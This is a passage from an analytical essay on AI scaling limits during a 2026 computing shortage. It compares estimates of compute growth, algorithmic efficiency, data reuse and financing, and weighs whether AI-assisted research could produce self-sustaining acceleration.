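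Growth in training compute has slowed only slightly since 2020. By Epoch AI's estimates, training took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025. That is a 1,600-fold increase in just over five years, or 4.2-fold a year, compared with 5.3-fold a year from 2012 to 2020. At the earlier rate, the largest run would have reached about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the time of Grok 4, which puts Grok 4 about eight months behind the earlier trend.

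CSET was therefore right that the old rate would not last, but wrong about how soon the limits would force a change of strategy. All three obstacles were real, but companies spent enough to keep expanding. General-purpose language models remained at the centre of the field. The forecast was more accurate about algorithms, since GPT-5 outperformed Grok 4 with much less computation.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* later made a similar forecast for a different reason. Larger projects take longer to finish, and investors who are unsure of the returns will prefer to expand in steps and check the results of each. This would slow scaling gradually and make a burst less likely, because investors would not spend all the money at once when their doubts ended.

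### Faster progress during the crunch of 2026

The overhang that Second Thoughts described in May 2026 included chip factories, digital text and office work. People already did this work on computers, so AI could take it over without anyone first having to digitise it. In the computing shortage that followed the overhang, rental prices for four-year-old H100s were rising and AI companies were tightening limits on customers' use. Second Thoughts expected the shortage to slow progress but not stop it.

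The essay's figure of a 1,000-fold increase in AI computing capacity since the beginning of 2022 is too high. The essay also gives a doubling time of seven months, which would mean less than a 200-fold increase by May 2026. The smaller increase is still enough to support the argument that AI drew on a large overhang.

The crunch has not slowed the ECI's rise so far. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. Extrapolating the earlier trend for reasoning models gives about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of the expected range. Measured from Astra's 166 in early September, the new score is about five months ahead of a trend of 14 points a year.

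Part of this lead may come from changes in the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method for calculating the scores. Scores can differ by about a point between editions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has 161 in one and 162 in another. A change of this size would explain only a small part of the six-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the trend.

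Leading developers could keep improving their models during the crunch partly because they could still take a larger share of the world's AI computation. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they did not yet use most of it. They could also limit customers' use to keep computation available for training.

AI itself may be another cause. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. It found that the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered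 this figure very uncertain.

If METR is right, research labour became more plentiful while chips and memory remained scarce. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published report, so outsiders cannot examine most of it. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the details could help others speed up their own work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

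Anthropic's record could also reflect a single jump. Its Claude Mythos model, from the spring of 2026, was well above the company's earlier trend. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Mythos may have been an unusually large model for Anthropic, in which case progress could slow again. It also warns that the company may have tuned its models to its own benchmarks.

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a one-time jump at Mythos and the same growth rate before and after it. Adding the unreleased models that METR examined makes a lasting rise in the growth rate more likely. Those models cover only a few months, so later releases will be a better test of whether the faster pace lasts.

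## How limits on AI differ from earlier technological limits

If AI is already speeding up its own development, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests, cotton mills and optical fibre may be poor guides to what happens when AI runs short of an input. Shortages could also be softened because better algorithms can save chips, developers can reuse data, and AI companies have the money to pay for their suppliers' factories. But AI is also the main customer for several of its own inputs, so a stall in AI could also slow progress in those inputs. All of these features have precedents in earlier technologies, and some of the differences are smaller than they look.

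### Algorithms that save computation

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If it triples in a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the computation. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is a threefold gain a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found a gain of about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly reduction in the computation needed to match a level of ability that has already been reached. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these estimates and adds its author's best guess.

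| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The ranges are wide because companies seldom reveal how much computation they used, so a few models can determine the result. In one example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the computation. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or more than 240 million. Similar estimates can also mislead, because they may measure different things. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, two of the three estimates at three- to fourfold a year concern training, and the third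 concerns running a finished model.

Even a threefold annual gain in efficiency could considerably soften the effect of a chip shortage. Suppose training computation normally grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, for a combined effect of 15-fold growth. If computation stopped growing, efficiency alone would still provide threefold growth, or 41% of the normal pace on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency normally grew tenfold a year, the figure would be 59%.

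### Gains that appear only in large training runs

That calculation assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. It compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger training run. Most of the other improvements tested brought small savings in computation that did not grow with the size of the run.

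They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model. At that size, switching to transformers reduces the compute needed 352-fold, balancing model size and training text by the Chinchilla rule reduces it 3.7-fold, and everything else reduces it 2.6-fold. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold, with transformers and the Chinchilla rule accounting for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the combined reduction might be only 20-fold.

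If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured efficiency gain came from larger training runs, so a chip shortage would slow growth in both computation and efficiency. A shortage would also make good methods harder to find, because a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable in a small test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest advances had needed a great deal of computation to develop and validate.

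Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme version of this dependence:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose algorithm quality and training computation both start at 100, giving a model a capability of 10,000. During a chip shortage, algorithm quality rises to 1,000 while computation stays at 100. If the better algorithms help only when computation also grows, capability stays the same during the shortage, then jumps 100-fold when computation rises to 1,000. If capability were algorithm quality multiplied by computation, it would rise tenfold during the shortage and tenfold afterwards. Algorithms that depend on scale would therefore make progress slower during a shortage and the jump afterwards larger.

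In reply, Cunningham and colleagues also argue that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have ever more chips. In a long chip shortage, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

The evidence for scale dependence also has gaps. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the results for large models depend on extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out improvements in data, which may matter more than improvements in design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. In the largest runs, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

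Changing both the data and the design improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year without a larger training run. Efficiency can therefore improve without more chips, but at this rate the developer whose computation stopped growing would progress at only 17% of the normal pace instead of 41%. The 17% estimate may be too low, because the experiments covered only the first stage of training and left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

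Earlier engineers also found ways to need less of a scarce input. Alternating current let power companies serve distant customers with less copper, and chip designers added cores when they could no longer raise clock speeds. AI differs mainly in that new methods can spread faster. Much of the improvement comes from software, which developers can often run on the chips they already have.

### Data that developers can use again

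Training on a web page leaves the page intact, whereas weaving uses up yarn. Any number of companies can train models on the same page at the same time, but two companies cannot use the same stack of memory at once. A better way of selecting training text can also spread as quickly as a file.

Patel and Han's experiments show how much developers can gain by selecting training data. The 2019 dataset in their experiments contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The makers of the 2025 dataset selected pages from a much larger web archive, using a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Most of the datasets came from that same archive, so developers got better data without waiting for people to write more.

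The archive is still finite, and stricter selection leaves less text. A developer who keeps only the best pages may have to repeat them dozens of times in training. According to Patel and Han, this gives worse results than using a larger collection of lower average quality. They also expect selection to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. People don't write new text fast enough to make up the difference.

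Developers can also pass on what a model has learned by training a smaller one to imitate it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% as much computation to train, according to Epoch AI.

Earlier industries also had reusable knowledge. Cotton manufacturers could copy the design of a loom, but they still had to build and run each one. Similarly, an AI developer can copy a dataset for almost nothing but needs chips to train a model on it. Extra passes over the same data, ensembles and synthetic data all replace some human text with computation, so they help least when chips are scarce as well as text.

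### Money that grows faster than factories

Revenue at leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Investors still finance most of their spending. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies are investing more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. AI companies can therefore respond to a shortage with large contracts and advance payments, while a hand-loom weaver could do little to finance a spinning mill.

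Even with enough money, a factory takes years to build. If a new memory plant takes three years and AI companies' revenue triples every year, their revenue will have grown 27-fold by the time the plant opens. They may be able to afford far more memory than manufacturers can make. The delay is shorter than the decade that manufacturers took to redesign their machine tools for high-speed steel, but demand for AI is also growing much faster.

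Local opposition can stop data-centre projects that have enough money. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by The Economist, which found that developers cancelled at least 20 American projects because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, the cancelled projects were worth $85 billion.

Dependence on investors is also a weakness, because they lend or buy shares based on what they expect AI to earn and can change their minds long before a factory is finished. Investors changed their minds about the makers of optical-fibre systems in 2000. Ample finance may shorten an AI shortage, but it could also disappear during a stall and make the stall longer.

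### A main customer for its own inputs

Inputs to earlier technologies often kept improving because other customers paid for them, as they did for aircraft engines and graphics chips. AI companies can no longer rely on other customers to fund improvements in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, because AI chips already use nearly all of the supply.

If a lack of data or ideas held AI back, its suppliers might invest less, which would leave less unused hardware when the shortage ended. Suppose processors improve 30% a year for three years because phone makers keep paying for them, while HBM does not improve at all because AI companies have stopped placing larger orders. The processors are then 2.2 times as good, but an accelerator that needs both in fixed proportions is no better than before. When AI recovers, its progress has to wait for memory makers to expand.

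Cotton is again a precedent, since spinners depended on weavers to buy their yarn. The more important objection is that companies could keep buying chips to run existing models, as they could during a ban on training larger models.

Researchers might even want more chips during a stall. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If training on more text stopped working, OpenAI would have a strong reason to run more experiments to find another approach. The overhang would shrink only if customers and investors also lost interest.

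### AI's help with its own shortages

AI companies can use their own products to get more out of scarce chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests programs, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%. If efficiency normally triples each year, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress.

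Later figures suggest a much larger role. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These are the company's own numbers, and more code does not necessarily mean better models.

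Direct tests of research ability give mixed results. When Anthropic compared its models' choices in AI research with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, versus 50% for the company's 2025 models. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete.

METR measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of a small model called NanoGPT as they spent more money. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors estimated that each further 1% speedup cost about $2,500 of labour. The result for agents comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence that they use up the easy improvements quickly.

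Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, so there is a precedent for AI helping to relieve its own hardware limits. AI could improve chip designs, but manufacturers would still need years to build factories and make the chips, whereas a software improvement can go into use almost immediately. AI is therefore more likely to reduce the number of chips that a task needs than to end a shortage of memory or electricity.

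### Whether research runs short of computation

Even if AI supplied unlimited research labour, it would still need computation to test its ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation in AI research, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that labour and computation are good substitutes.

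Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, replacing raw computation with the number of experiments that a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

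The same companies can produce both results. Suppose computation becomes half as expensive relative to wages, and companies give each researcher six times as much, which implies an elasticity of about 2.6. If the largest models now also take six times as much computation to train, each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before. Each of these experiments costs three times as much relative to wages, yet companies have not replaced any of them with labour, so the elasticity appears to be zero when measured in full-size experiments.

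The answer therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test of fixed size is good enough, cheap AI labour can make up for scarce computation by choosing and designing tests more carefully. If researchers have to test ideas at nearly full size, additional labour soon stops helping. In that case, Whitfill and Wu's model produces an explosion in algorithmic progress only if new ideas become easier to find as the field advances, which they consider implausible.

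The data cannot settle the matter, partly because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that research computation was always one third of training computation. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI implies that experiments used nine times as much computation as final training runs. A different ratio would not affect the results if it stayed the same over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

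### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues asked when AI's help with research would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps improving faster even though the numbers of people and chips stay the same. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$r \times e \times s > 1$$

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, and e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The term s is the number of ECI points a model gains when efficiency rises 2.72-fold. The value of r is set at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year, and s is set at 6.5. Each ECI point then has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

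To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with Claude. The ECI of Anthropic's models had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They consider even this too high, because the staff probably overestimated the benefit. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

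Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, are more concerned about what happens once AI can do all of the research. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no other input ran short, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They agree that current productivity gains are below the threshold but believe newer systems are approaching it. They call the evidence on computation mixed because researchers might learn to predict the results of large runs from much smaller ones.

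Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion is sensitive to r. If r is 1.2, the threshold falls from 15% to 13% per ECI point, and if r is 1.9, it falls to 8%, just below their estimate of 9%. But if Claude only doubled the productivity of Anthropic's staff, that estimate would drop to about 4%, below all three thresholds. OpenAI's research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold a year, since the share of its research computation devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If effort grew faster but progress stayed the same, r would be lower.

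*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the money that better AI earns, which can pay for more research and hardware. In its simulation, growth becomes unlimited within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow such an acceleration but not stop it.

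Others expect more friction. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts nearly linear progress because adding agents and computation also adds waste and repetition. Epoch AI's comparison predicts that computation will be a strong bottleneck, but still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within one year. Much of the disagreement is about future systems, so measuring the feedback's present strength cannot resolve it.

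Feedback that is strong for a while can also produce a short burst of progress, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect one when AI can improve some parts of training but not others. Once AI has made those parts very efficient, the remaining parts use most of the computation, so by Amdahl's law further improvements to the efficient parts save little. Progress can speed up again if AI learns to improve the remaining parts too.
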